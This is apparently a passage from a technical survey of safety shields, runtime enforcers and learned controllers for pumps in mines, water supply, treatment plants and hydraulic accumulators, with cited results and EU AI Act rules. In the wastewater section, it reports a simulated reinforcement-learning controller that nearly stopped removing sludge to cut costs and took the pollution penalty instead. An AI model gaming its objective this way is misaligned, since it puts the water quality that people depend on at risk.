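If a designer leaves out p₁ and checks each reservoir alone, the upper reservoir can overflow. With the lower reservoir at 3.4 metres and the upper one at 3.6, both checks allow the pumps to stay off, and an hour later both levels may be 3.9 metres. The lower pump then has to run, because its reservoir would otherwise reach 4.4 metres. The upper reservoir receives 110 m³ and can lose only 90 m³, so it rises to 4.1 metres and overflows, even though both pumps are running and each can remove more water than seeps into its own reservoir.

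A joint calculation avoids this by keeping room in the upper reservoir when the lower one is high. With both pumps running at the largest inflow, the water level falls by 0.3 metres an hour in the lower reservoir and rises by 0.2 metres an hour in the upper one.

| Level in the lower reservoir | Highest safe level in the upper reservoir |
|---|---|
| up to 3.5 m | 4.0 m |
| 3.5 to 3.8 m | 3.8 m |
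| 3.8 to 4.0 m | 3.6 m |

In the last row, the lower pump takes up to two hours to bring its reservoir down to 3.5 metres, the level at which the pump can stop, so the upper reservoir needs 0.4 metres of spare room. A controller that follows electricity prices is especially likely to leave too little room, because it lets all the reservoirs fill during the same expensive hours and then has to empty them together.

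The alternative is to treat the water from below as part of the upper reservoir's inflow. The upper pump must then handle 110 m³ an hour, which a 90 m³ pump cannot do, so no separate shield exists. With a 120 m³ pump, each reservoir could have its own shield, and the proof would work upwards from the lowest level, much as the platoon proof works forwards from the last car. But the upper pump could then stay off only until the water reached 2.9 metres, unless its shield also received a signal that the lower pump was off.

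### Two safety rules that conflict

A mine's safety rules can also conflict. In a classic test problem, the pump must run when the water is high but must not run while methane is present, because a spark could ignite the gas. A shield can satisfy both rules if high water and methane never occur together. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how a shield can repair its own specification when this assumption holds in training but fails in deployment.

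In that version, high water starts at 10 units and the cap is 18. Methane episodes last four steps on average, and up to 2 units of water flow in per step. If an average episode begins just as the water reaches 10, the largest inflow raises it to the cap. About a third of episodes last longer. At that inflow, the shield then has to break one of the rules, and someone has to decide in advance which one.

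### Limits in a drinking-water network

In a drinking-water network, pumps fill the tanks and customers empty them, so the inequality is reversed. A pump may stay off only if the largest possible demand would still leave enough water in the tank for fires and for pump or power failures.

Kley-Holsteg (2026), in *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems*, calculates this reserve from demand forecasts for a German supplier. The tank should hold enough water to meet an hour of demand without pumping, with demand taken as the average of the worst 5% of forecasts. A lower, critical limit covers 45 minutes. Both limits change with expected demand, so the tank should hold more before a busy hour than during a quiet night. Because the limits use an average of bad cases, demand can still exceed them. The method uses optimisation rather than reinforcement learning, and it gives the limits priority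 over cost but does not guarantee that the tank stays above them. It cut costs by up to 9% compared with a schedule that ignored prices, but somewhat increased operational risk.

Low pressure can leave taps dry and let dirty groundwater in through leaks, while high pressure can burst pipes. Pressure is harder to control than the level of a tank. The level depends on the flows into and out of the tank, but the pressure at a tap depends on the whole pipe network and on how much water other customers are using. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks*, an earlier paper from Aalborg University, uses reinforcement learning partly because a reliable model is hard to obtain. The same difficulty makes it hard to compute a shield for pressure.

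### Penalties for low and high pressure

Two learned controllers from 2026 penalise pressure violations but do not rule them out. *PI-HydroGNN* (Chinnadurai, KarthiPrem et al., 2026) describes one trained for Anytown, a simulated test network with 25 nodes, three pumps and one tank. The controller received pressure predictions from a neural network that had learned some of the physics of pipe flow. The system used 9.6% less pump energy than purely data-driven methods and reduced the rate of pressure violations by 68.9%, but nearly a third of the violations remained.

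In *WaterAdmin*, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to forecast demand from descriptions of local events and a smaller neural network to set the pumps and valves. They tested the system on Net3, a simulated network with 97 nodes and three tanks, where the pressure should stay between 20 and 100 psi (14 to 70 metres of water).

| Controller | Above the upper limit | Below the lower limit | Energy per hour |
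|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 93.49% | 3.09% | 30.01 MWh |
| Neural network alone | 19.56% | 17.73% | 2.96 MWh |
| With six-hour language-model forecasts | 7.57% | 14.95% | 0.85 MWh |

The rules kept the pressure too high almost all the time, which makes them a very weak baseline for the 97% energy saving. The neural network alone is a fairer baseline, and adding forecasts to it reduced both kinds of violation and cut energy use by 71%. However, the best controller still left the pressure too low about five times as often as the rules did. Wen and colleagues call their penalty a "barrier function", but it only affects training. Unlike the control barrier functions used as safety filters, it does not check or change actions once the controller is running.

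### A supervisor that missed a tank

A supervisor can override a learned controller and still not guarantee that the system stays within its safety limits. *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling for Safe and Cost-efficient Water Distribution Networks*, by Islam, Yao and colleagues, tests such a supervisor on D-Town, a simulated network with 400 junctions, 11 pumps and seven tanks. A reinforcement learner decides every hour which of five groups of pumps to run. Hand-written rules then change the decision if a tank is outside its range of 20% to 80% full, or if the recent trend suggests it soon will be. Other rules can increase pumping when demand is high.

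Islam and colleagues ran the network for 168 hours with and without the supervisor and measured how often each tank stayed within its range. They left out Tank 2, which the pumps do not affect.

| Tank | Learner alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 97% |
| 3 | 64% | 94% |
| 4 | 61% | 62% |
| 5 | 80% | 92% |
| 6 | 98% | 83% |
| 7 | 69% | 81% |
| All six | 76% | 85% |

Tank 6 got worse because it shares a pump group with Tank 7, and the rules for that group cover only Tank 7. This is the two-reservoir problem in a realistic network, where an action that corrects one tank can push another out of its range.

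The supervisor also raised the average cost from 0.168 to 0.218 on the paper's normalised scale, an increase of 30%. The tanks were still out of range 15% of the time because the rules react to violations and trends without calculating which levels the pumps can recover from under the largest demand. More rules might help, but it is impossible to know whether there are enough without that calculation.

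### A guarantee relative to a trusted controller

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, do enforce a limit and prove that their method respects it. Their simulated plant is a building with 80 m³ of water storage on the roof and a target of 40 m³. They measure risk by adding up the squared distance from the target and the squared electricity use, each with a weight, over every hour of the day. The learned controller's total must always satisfy

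risk so far ≤ (1 + λ) · risk of a trusted controller so far

With λ = 0.4, it may take at most 40% more risk than the trusted controller would have taken. The enforcer works as follows in each hour:

1. It simulates the trusted controller facing the same demand, and updates that controller's imaginary water level and risk.
2. It works out how much risk the learned controller's proposal would add.
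3. It adds a reserve that grows with the difference between the real and the imaginary water level.
4. If the total is within the limit, the proposal goes to the pump. Otherwise the enforcer moves it towards the trusted action until the total fits.

Without the reserve, the learned controller could use up its whole allowance while its tank level was far from the trusted controller's. The trusted controller might then have a very low-risk hour that the real tank could not match, and no action would be permitted. Yang and colleagues prove that, with the reserve, the trusted action always remains available.

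The tests used a year of demand for 20 buildings. The average energy cost was $7,344 with the trusted controller. The enforced controller reduced it by 6% to $6,872 with λ = 0.4 and by 9% to $6,690 with λ = 0.8, and it never broke the limit. The learned controller without the enforcer cost $6,169 but often broke the limit. Constrained reinforcement learning, which limits only the expected risk, also broke it.

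However, this guarantee limits only the total squared distance from the target, so it does not set a minimum water level. A tank that is 10 m³ off target for 16 hours has the same total as one that is exactly on target for 15 hours and empty in the sixteenth. The reserve makes such a sudden change harder, but the theorem does not rule it out. The guarantee also depends on how well the trusted controller performs. When Yang and colleagues added large random errors to the demand, the worst-case risk score rose from 2.04 to 4.09 for the trusted controller and from 2.76 to 4.36 for the enforced controller with λ = 0.4.

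Engineers can enforce fixed tank limits without a learned controller. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) presents a method that plans pumping so that every tank stays within its limits for all demand errors up to an assumed bound, and tests it on a model of the network in Randers, Denmark. Each planned flow can depend on the errors observed by then, so the plan need not allow for the worst case of every hour at once. A learned scheduler could propose the pumping and such a planner could correct it, as in a predictive safety filter. For a single tank, the pump rule with the inequality reversed would also correct the scheduler's proposals, and it is short enough to run on the industrial controller that switches the pump.

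## Water treatment: enforcement at the industrial controller

The industrial controller that switches a pump on and off is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeats one short program. In each repetition, or scan cycle, the PLC reads the sensors, works out what the pumps and valves should do, and sends them commands. If a cycle takes longer than a fixed limit, the PLC stops and reports an error.

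Almost every command in a treatment plant passes through a PLC, whether it comes from an operator, a hand-written program or a neural network on another computer. An enforcer between the PLC and the equipment can therefore check commands without information about their origin, and it can stay in place when engineers replace the software that generates them.

### Editing commands within a scan

In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu designed an enforcer for programmable logic controllers (PLCs) whose programs an intruder may have altered. It runs on a separate device with no internet or USB connection. The device can be simple because it only enforces a few properties, while the PLC runs the plant.

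The enforcer is an edit automaton, a finite-state machine that can allow an action, suppress it or insert another action before it. Suppose the rule is that a pump must stay off when its tank is low. A scan in which the PLC breaks this rule goes as follows:

1. The enforcer passes the reading "low" to the PLC and moves to a state in which the only acceptable command is "pump off".
2. The PLC sends "pump on", and the enforcer suppresses it.
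3. The PLC signals the end of its scan. The enforcer inserts "pump off" and then lets the scan end.

Bloem and colleagues rejected suppression and insertion for systems that must produce an output at every step. The industrial controller's scan cycle makes both workable, because the enforcer can supply any missing output before the scan ends.

Lanotte and colleagues prove that the enforcer leaves command sequences unchanged if they already satisfy the property (transparency) and never outputs a sequence that violates it (soundness). Every scan also ends after a finite number of actions. These results hold even when the PLC exchanges messages with other PLCs in a network.

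An enforcer could cause a deadlock if it kept waiting for an acceptable command that the PLC never sent. This enforcer waits only until the end of the scan. The PLC then stands by while the enforcer sends a complete safe sequence, and they start the next scan together. The proof requires the property to allow for the pause at the start of each scan of the PLC's program. Lanotte and colleagues also assume that the PLC finishes in less than half the permitted time (under 50 milliseconds if the limit is 100), so that the enforcer can replace a whole scan if necessary.

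Many useful rules cover more than one scan. To prevent a tank from overflowing, for example, a rule might require the inlet valve to close within a set number of scans after a request to open it. But a valve that closed for a single scan and reopened would satisfy this rule while the tank kept filling. Lanotte and colleagues therefore also require the valve to stay closed for a minimum time. If the level rises by 2 cm a minute with the valve open and falls by 1 cm a minute with it closed, it takes 20 minutes of draining to reverse 10 minutes of filling. Engineers have to calculate such times because the enforcer contains no model of the tank.

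### Tests on a model of the Singapore testbed

The Secure Water Treatment testbed in Singapore is a small working version of an industrial treatment plant. Lanotte and colleagues simulated a simplified version with three tanks, but ran the three PLC programs on small physical computers and the enforcers on configurable chips. Pumps fill tank 1, and a valve lets its water flow through a filter into tank 2. Tank 3 stores water for washing the filter.

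Lanotte and colleagues altered the PLC programs in five ways. The table shows the rules that mattered in each case.

| Altered behaviour | Rule enforced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PLC 1 never closes the valve | pumps stay off when tank 1 is full | tank 2 overflows |
| PLC 1 never closes the valve | valve also closes in the same scan as any request to close it | no overflow |
| PLC 2 calculates with too low a water level | PLC 2 asks for the valve to close when tank 2 is full | no overflow |
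| PLC 1 opens and closes the valve rapidly | valve cannot both open and close within 10 seconds | valve protected |
| PLC 2 asks for rapid opening and closing | same rule, enforced at PLC 1 | valve protected |
| PLC 3 runs its pump when tank 3 is empty | pump stays off for a set time once tank 3 is low | pump protected |

In the first test, the enforcer applied its rule correctly, but tank 2 overflowed anyway. The soundness theorem still holds, because it concerns the sequence of signals and commands rather than the water. A shield computed from a model of both tanks would have included the valve. Here the engineers had to notice the missing rule themselves, much as the supervisor in the D-Town pump network needed a rule for Tank 6.

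The third test succeeded because the enforcer received the true water level directly from the sensor, before the altered program could change it. A faulty sensor would give the enforcer a wrong level too. Lanotte and colleagues leave this problem to future work, along with measurement noise, which could make an enforcer correct a PLC that is working properly.

The chips were fast enough to add almost no delay. A rule covering 1,000 scans used 5% of a chip's resources, and one covering 10,000 scans used 13%. At one millisecond per scan, 10,000 scans last ten seconds and an hour takes 3.6 million scans, so rules for slow processes would need longer scans or a more compact way of counting time.

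### Replacing the program with a learned one

The PLCs in these tests ran short hand-written programs, but the theorems do not depend on how a program chooses its commands. Soundness and freedom from deadlock therefore also hold for a neural network if it uses the same signals and commands and finishes each scan in time. A slower network could run on another computer while the PLC forwards the network's latest proposed command.

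Transparency also carries over, but it is less useful if the network often proposes forbidden commands. When several safe commands are available, the enforcer chooses one by a fixed order of priority that does not account for cost or water quality. No theorem bounds the resulting loss in plant performance.

Another difficulty is that the tested rules use a few distinct signals, such as "low", "high", "on" and "off", while a learned dosing controller produces a number. Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers*, use rules that can include numbers and timers. They apply these rules to a small racing car steered by a neural network that runs in a cycle like a PLC's. The car may drive at full throttle only while the nearest object ahead is more than 1.2 units away. After an obstacle, it needs several clear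 readings in a row before returning to full throttle, so one noisy reading isn't enough. A similar rule could switch a dosing pump from a learned controller to a conventional one when the incoming water suddenly turns muddy.

### Learned control in working plants

*GVFs in the Real World* (2023), which tested learned predictions at a drinking-water plant, notes that a change in chemical dosing affects the pressure on the filter within 30 minutes, while overdosing can make the filter less efficient over months. A learned controller that accounted only for effects within the next hour could therefore damage the filter without detecting it.

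Researchers in Alberta first experimented at a pilot plant that sent all its treated water to the sewer so that the tests could not affect the local supply, according to *ISL Adapt* by Amii, a Canadian AI institute. RL Core, a company founded by two of the institute's researchers, has since put reinforcement learning into regular use. According to The Logic's *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*, its software adjusts chemical doses and filter washing in Drayton Valley, a town of about 8,000 people. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports a 13% reduction in chemical use and a 15% reduction in water wasted in washing the filters. According to Amii's *From Research to Reality*, three plants in Alberta and British Columbia use the company's system.

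*K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) reports that South Korea's public water company, K-water, has extended its AI system from a pilot at Hwaseong to 43 plants. Learned models set valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules every one to five minutes. The software sorts incoming water into ten types and predicts the right dose of coagulant, which makes fine dirt clump together and sink. Operators who relied on laboratory tests needed more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change. The models learn from one to three years of plant records rather than by trial and error. A summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in the dosing rates as minimal.

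K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* reports reductions at Hwaseong of more than 4% in chemical costs and 5% in electricity costs, while Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a certification page, lists 14% for chemical use and 10% for power. The same page lists a "carbon reduction rate" of 117%, so K-water's lower figures seem more reliable. None of these figures show how often the models set a bad dose or what corrected it.

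In wastewater treatment, learned controllers mostly manage aeration. Blowers supply oxygen to the bacteria that break down pollution. Too little air leaves ammonium in the water, and too much wastes electricity. *Real-time model predictive control of a wastewater treatment plant* (2020) reported better water quality and energy savings in a field test at a plant for about 500,000 people, but much of the research still uses simulators. *Learning-based data-enabled economic predictive control with convex optimization for nonlinear systems* (2025) tests its controller on a standard simulated plant with 145 state variables, far too many for a grid-based shield. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) uses a learned model only to help operators compare aeration plans for the next 12 to 36 hours.

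*Understanding the Potential for Reinforcement Learning Based WRRF Control Optimization* simulates the same standard plant and illustrates why a learned controller needs firm limits. Sludge disposal was the largest operating cost, so the controller almost stopped removing sludge and incurred the pollution penalty instead. A minimum removal rate in the PLC would have prevented this, however small the penalty.

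### Setpoint limits and looking ahead

Learned software often sends the PLC a setpoint, a target such as a chemical dose, and leaves it to the PLC to run the pump. Engineers can surround that setpoint with several conventional safeguards:

| Safeguard | Example for chlorine dosing |
|---|---|
| Setpoint range | the PLC accepts only doses between 0 and 2 mg per litre |
| Rate limit | the dose may change by at most 0.5 mg per litre each hour |
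| Alarm | a high chlorine reading alerts the operator |
| Operator override | the operator switches to manual control |
| Hard-wired interlock | a flow switch cuts power to the dosing pump when the water stops |

The interlock differs from the others because it is an electrical circuit that works even if all the software fails.

RL Core's product keeps some of these safeguards. According to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, the software runs on top of the plant's existing controls. 01net's *RLCore Unveils RLTune*, which reproduces the company's press release, adds that operators set guardrails, give the software more autonomy in steps and can override it at any time. An override is useful when an operator knows something the software does not, such as that a football match will raise the load on the plant. But it works only if someone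 notices the problem. The company promotes the product partly on the grounds that operators have no time to adjust a dose every five minutes, so they are unlikely to have time to check every adjustment either.

WaterWorld mentions no rate limits or interlocks, and Shin's slides give no dosing limits for the Korean plants. The plants very probably have such safeguards, since conventional dosing systems need them too, but outsiders cannot judge how much the plants' safety depends on them.

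A setpoint range applies the same bounds whatever the state of the plant, while a shield takes account of what the action would lead to. Suppose chlorinated water flows through a well-mixed tank that holds ten hours' supply, and the concentration c in the tank must not exceed 1 mg per litre. The controller chooses a dose once an hour. Ignoring chlorine lost in reactions, the concentration an hour later is

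c + 0.095 · (dose − c)

A dose of 2 mg per litre raises the concentration from 0.5 to 0.64 mg per litre. The same dose at 0.95 raises it to 1.05, which exceeds the safety limit even though the dose is within the PLC's range. A shield would allow a dose of 2 only at concentrations up to 0.89. A fixed range could prevent the violation only by capping every dose at 1 mg per litre, and the tank would then recover from a concentration of 0.2 less than half as fast.

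A rate limit that protects the equipment from sudden changes can also make it harder to keep the water safe. Under the limit in the table, a dose of 2 can fall only to 1.5 in the following hour, so the concentration keeps rising. The shield therefore has to look further ahead and allow a dose of 2 only when the concentration is at most 0.83 mg per litre.

Like the look-ahead rules for pumps, the shield needs a reliable model of the tank. Such a model is harder to build for chlorine than for water level, because chlorine reacts with impurities in amounts that change with the source water. A setpoint range needs no such model, which probably explains much of its appeal to operators.

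### The EU AI Act and water supply

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of the water supply. Obligations for high-risk systems include risk management, data governance and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain which systems this covers. The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that authorities will use them as a benchmark.

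Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity against risks that could injure people or damage property. Software that only improves efficiency or reduces cost does not count. The Commission's two examples for water are an AI pressure sensor in a monitoring system and an AI system that predicts sewer overflows affecting drinking water. The rules also cover waste water, but only for operators that a member state has designated as critical, so many small plants may fall outside them.

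Whether a learned dosing controller counts as high-risk is less clear. Its owner may describe it as a way to save chemicals, but a wrong dose of disinfectant can make people ill. The draft's road traffic examples count AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk but exclude traffic analysis that does not directly change anything. By analogy, software that sets a chlorine dose should be more likely to count as high-risk than software that advises an operator.

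Under the draft, authorities should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A conventional enforcer or interlock could therefore help keep the learned controller out of the high-risk category, which gives operators a legal as well as a technical reason to install one. A learned monitor that supervises a safety system could itself be high-risk.

These obligations do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, the category that includes water supply. AI built into products under EU safety legislation has until 2 August 2028.

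## The oil pump and accumulator: keeping volume within limits

A pump in a hydraulic circuit, like one in a mine or a water network, keeps the volume of stored liquid between two limits. But the oil circuit works in seconds rather than hours, and the machine it supplies can briefly use oil faster than the pump delivers it.

Oil hardly compresses, so it cannot store pressure by itself. Hydraulic circuits therefore use an accumulator, a vessel in which a bladder or diaphragm separates the oil from a gas, usually nitrogen. Oil from the pump compresses the gas, and the gas pushes the oil out again when the machine needs it. *Preliminary descriptions of case studies* (Hermanns, Hougaard and colleagues, 2009) describes a controller for such a circuit by the German company HYDAC, which became a test case for a European research project. More oil in the accumulator raises the pressure, which uses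 more energy and wears out the pump and the bladder. The controller should therefore keep the volume low without letting the machine run short of oil.

*Automatic Synthesis of Robust and Optimal Controllers* (Cassez, Jessen and colleagues, 2009) requires the oil volume to stay between 4.9 and 25.1 litres. The pump delivers 2.2 litres per second when it is on, and must wait at least two seconds between switches. The machine repeats the same pattern every 20 seconds.

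| Seconds into the cycle | Machine draws (litres per second) | Change in volume with the pump on (litres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | +2.2 |
| 2 to 4 | 1.2 | +1.0 |
| 4 to 8 | 0 | +2.2 |
| 8 to 10 | 1.2 | +1.0 |
| 10 to 12 | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| 12 to 14 | 0 | +2.2 |
| 14 to 16 | 1.7 | +0.5 |
| 16 to 18 | 0.5 | +1.7 |
| 18 to 20 | 0 | +2.2 |

Whenever the machine draws oil, the rate may differ from the value in the table by up to 0.1 litres per second, the disturbance bound. An average cycle uses 14.2 litres, which the pump can replace in about six and a half seconds, so the controller mainly has to decide when to run the pump. Between 10 and 12 seconds into the cycle, the volume falls even with the pump on, so the accumulator must already hold some oil in reserve.

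### HYDAC's two controllers

HYDAC's simpler controller starts the pump when the volume falls to a floor and stops it at a ceiling. Cassez and colleagues set the floor at 5.76 litres and the ceiling at 25.04. During the two-second peak, the machine may draw 0.4 litres per second more than the pump delivers, which lowers the volume by 0.8 litres. The volume reading may also be wrong by 0.06 litres. Adding both amounts to the 4.9-litre minimum gives the floor of 5.76.

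They proved this two-point controller safe with PHAVer, a program that computes which states a hybrid system can reach. The controller stays safe under the two-second rule because the pump stops with about 25 litres in the accumulator and the machine can take at most 5.2 litres before the pump may restart. The drawback is the high volume of oil in the accumulator, which averaged 13.45 litres in simulation.

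HYDAC's engineers also wrote a "Smart" controller. According to *Timed Controller Synthesis*, by Cassez, Larsen and colleagues, it records the pressure every 10 milliseconds and uses the record to plan when to switch the pump on and off in the machine's next cycle. If the pressure leaves a set range, the two-point controller takes over, much as in a Simplex architecture. The average volume fell to 11.16 litres, but the engineers could not prove that the 400-line program was safe.

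Cassez and colleagues could not analyse the whole program either, so they tested a simplified version that runs the pump at the same times in every cycle. The pump replaces the average draw of 14.2 litres per cycle, but the machine may use up to a litre more, and the fixed timetable never makes up the difference. Using PHAVer, they found that the volume could leave its limits after four cycles. The full program adjusts its timetable and has a fallback, so this result does not settle whether it is safe.

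### Planning one cycle at a time

The 2009 controller reads the volume once, at the start of each cycle, and then follows a plan with at most two pump runs. Cassez and colleagues required every plan to meet two conditions, whatever the machine draws within its bound:

1. The volume stays between 5 and 25 litres throughout the cycle.
2. The cycle ends with a volume from which another safe plan can start.

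The second condition extends the proof from one cycle to any number of them. It also leaves a small margin for measurement and timing errors.

The game solver Uppaal Tiga, which also computed the 2015 cruise-control strategy, searched for the plans with the lowest volume. To keep the search manageable, it used volume steps of 0.1 litres and time steps of a second or half a second. A violation could occur between these steps, so Cassez and colleagues checked the resulting controller again in continuous time with PHAVer, allowing for switching errors of 0.01 seconds and reading errors of 0.06 litres. The controller, which has 14 plans for different starting volumes between 5.1 and 8.9 litres, passed this check.

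In simulation, the best of the new controllers averaged 7.44 litres, 33% less than the Smart controller and 45% less than the two-point controller. The new controller whose verification is reported in detail has a wider margin and averaged 7.64 litres, 32% and 43% less. These are reductions in oil volume, and the energy saving may be quite different. HYDAC expected smarter refilling to save about 40% of the energy on average, yet its Smart controller held only 17% less oil than the two-point controller in these simulations.

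### A better optimum through algebra

Zhao, Zhan and colleagues (2012), in *A "Hybrid" Approach for Synthesizing Optimal Controllers of Hybrid Systems*, avoided the fixed time steps by writing the requirement as a logical formula. In words, it reads:

for every starting volume between L and U, there are switching times such that, for every permitted draw, the volume stays within its limits and ends the cycle between L and U

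Quantifier elimination turns this into an equivalent formula without "for every" or "there are", leaving three simple conditions. L must be at least 5.1 litres, U must be at most 24.9 litres, and the two must be at least 2.4 litres apart. The last condition is easy to confirm by hand, because the machine's use over a cycle can vary by 2 litres in total, and measurement and timing errors require another 0.2 litres at each end.

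Zhao and colleagues then looked for the range and switching times that gave the lowest average volume over a cycle, assuming the worst starting volume in the range. With two pump runs per cycle, they reached 7.53 litres, compared with 7.95 for the best 2009 controller on the same measure. A third run reduced this to 7.35 litres, and they proved that a fourth would not lower it further.

Their optimal two-run plan for a starting volume of 6.5 litres leaves little oil in reserve. The pump runs from 3.08 to 5.08 seconds and from 9.91 to 14.27 seconds. If the machine's use is exactly average, the volume is 5.7 litres at 12 seconds, when the peak ends. Subtracting up to 0.6 litres for above-average use and 0.2 litres for measurement and timing errors leaves exactly 4.9 litres.

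This is optimal only for controllers that read the volume once per cycle and obey the two-second rule. *Optimal and Robust Controller Synthesis* (Bacci, Bouyer and colleagues, 2018) relaxed the rule so that the pump could run for less than two seconds at a time.

| Controller | Most pump runs per cycle | Starting volume (litres) | Worst-case average (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassez and colleagues | 2 | 5.1 to 8.3 | 7.95 |
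| Zhao and colleagues | 2 | 5.1 to 7.5 | 7.53 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 | 5.2 to 8.1 | 7.35 |
| Bacci and colleagues | 5 | 5.1 to 9.1 | 7.24 |
| Bacci and colleagues | 10 | 5.1 to 7.16 | 6.15 |

Most of the improvement in the last row probably comes from letting the controller switch the pump more often, which the real pump may not tolerate. Bacci and colleagues also computed controllers for a circuit whose flow rates are known exactly. In simulation, these averaged 5.79 litres with five pump runs and 5.41 with ten. They present these figures as what a company could achieve by investing in more precise equipment.

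### When the pump may switch off

A shield has to decide at each moment whether the learned controller may switch the pump off, rather than follow a plan for the whole cycle. The two-second lockout makes this decision hard to reverse.

Suppose the controller wants to switch off 10 seconds into the cycle, just as the peak begins. The machine may draw 2.5 + 0.1 = 2.6 litres per second, and the pump cannot restart for two seconds. The volume can therefore fall by 5.2 litres, and switching off is safe only if the accumulator holds at least

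4.9 + 2 × 2.6 = 10.1 litres

The peak ends two seconds later. The machine draws no oil from 12 to 14 seconds, so the controller could then switch the pump off with only 4.9 litres in the accumulator.

Looking two seconds ahead is not always enough. If the pump stops at 8 seconds, the machine can take 2.6 litres during the lockout, which suggests that the accumulator must hold at least 7.5 litres when the pump stops. But the pump then restarts at the beginning of the peak, when the volume keeps falling by up to 0.4 litres per second even with the pump on. The volume could drop from 7.5 litres to 4.1 by the end of the peak, so the true minimum is 8.3 litres.

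| Pump switches off at | Most the machine can draw during the lockout | Further fall after the restart | Least safe volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 0 | 0 | 4.9 litres |
| 7 s | 1.3 litres | 0 | 6.2 litres |
| 8 s | 2.6 litres | 0.8 litres | 8.3 litres |
| 9 s | 3.9 litres | 0.4 litres | 9.2 litres |
| 10 s | 5.2 litres | 0 | 10.1 litres |
| 11 s | 2.6 litres | 0 | 7.5 litres |
| 12 s | 0 | 0 | 4.9 litres |
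| 14 s | 3.6 litres | 0 | 8.5 litres |
| 16 s | 1.2 litres | 0 | 6.1 litres |

These figures assume an exact volume reading. With the sensor error from 2009, each minimum rises by 0.06 litres.

A shield that received the volume but not the time as input would have to require 10.1 litres at every moment. It would be safe but not maximally permissive. For example, it would block the first stop in the plan by Zhao and colleagues, at 5.08 seconds, when the accumulator holds about 8.5 litres and the machine is idle. The shield's inputs must also include whether the pump is on and how long ago it last switched, because the same volume can be safe if the pump is free to start and unsafe if it is locked out.

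By the same calculation, HYDAC's two-point controller also seems to be a weak baseline. Under the published bounds, its ceiling could be 10.16 litres instead of 25.04, with 10.1 litres to cover the worst lockout and 0.06 litres for sensor error. With average draw, that controller would settle into two pump runs per cycle and hold about 7.9 litres on average. Lowering the ceiling would therefore achieve most of the 45% improvement without any planning. Zhao and colleagues estimate a long-run average of about 7.1 litres for their two-run controller, so using the time in the cycle lowers the average by about another 0.8 litres. However, HYDAC had reasons for a high ceiling, since it makes the pump start much less often and keeps a reserve for machines with unknown demand patterns.

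### A shield for a learned controller

Brorholt and colleagues computed such a shield in 2023 by the same sampling method as for cruise control, with a simulator of the oil circuit in place of the cars. Before that, Bacci and colleagues had mentioned an existing method that learned when to switch the pump and discouraged violations with high penalties, but offered no absolute guarantee against them. They proposed using reinforcement learning to choose among strategies already known to be safe, which a pre-shield makes possible.

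The size of the cells again decided whether a shield existed.

| Cell size | Cells | Sample points per dimension | Computing time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 280,000 | 2 | 3 min 7 s | starting state counted as unsafe |
| 0.1 | 1.1 million | 2 | 32 min 15 s | 99.9995% to 100% safe |
| 0.1 | 1.1 million | 3 | 1 h 37 min | 99.9995% to 100% safe |
| 0.1 | 1.1 million | 4 | 5 h 23 min | 99.9995% to 100% safe |

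The percentages are again 99% confidence intervals. Increasing the sample points from two to four multiplied the computing time by ten, compared with less than three for cruise control. Brorholt and colleagues attribute the long times to the number of dimensions, which is the highest of their five models. The lockout adds to this number because the shield has to track it.

Their map of the shield's decisions agrees with the lockout calculation. When the pump is on and the volume is low, the shield forbids switching off because the accumulator could run short during the next two seconds. The range of volumes where this applies varies with the time in the cycle. Near the upper limit, the shield forces the pump off. It can wait until the last moment because a pump that has been on long enough can stop immediately. A controller that keeps the volume low should rarely get near that limit.

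As with the cars, controllers trained with the shield performed better than those given it only after training. Brorholt and colleagues compared their learned controllers with one another but not with the plans from 2009 and 2012, so it is unclear how much learning improves on those plans. A learned controller should have some advantage, because it can react to the volume during the cycle, whereas the older controllers commit to a plan for 20 seconds. It also minimises the expected volume rather than the average from the worst starting point.

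The shield's guarantee is weaker than the 2009 proof, which covers any number of cycles and every draw within the bound. The shield has only passed the same random test as the cruise-control shield. If each run lasted 120 seconds, then even with that result a machine working day and night could break the limit as often as once every nine months, though the true rate may well be far lower. The shield could be checked formally, because PHAVer and quantifier elimination have both handled this plant. Brorholt and colleagues name formal verification of the finished strategies as future work.

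### Leaks, warm gas and a changed cycle

All these guarantees assume that the pump, accumulator and machine keep behaving as modelled. Hermanns and colleagues list several possible deviations, including leakage, a pump output that varies with pressure, and fluctuations in the cycle.

A slow leak is the mildest of these. If the circuit loses 0.01 litres per second, the volume ends up another 0.12 litres lower after 12 seconds under the plan that starts at 6.5 litres, so it can fall to 4.78 litres. This slightly breaks the guarantee, but the shortage does not build up because the controller reads the volume again at the start of the next cycle. With a shield that reads the volume continually, the circuit loses only 0.02 litres to the leak during a lockout. A weaker pump matters more, because at 2.1 litres per second instead of 2.2, the volume can fall by 1 litre rather than 0.8 during the peak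 with the pump on.

Temperature affects the reading itself. For reasons of cost and physical conditions, HYDAC's controller measures only the pressure and calculates the volume from it, using the approximation

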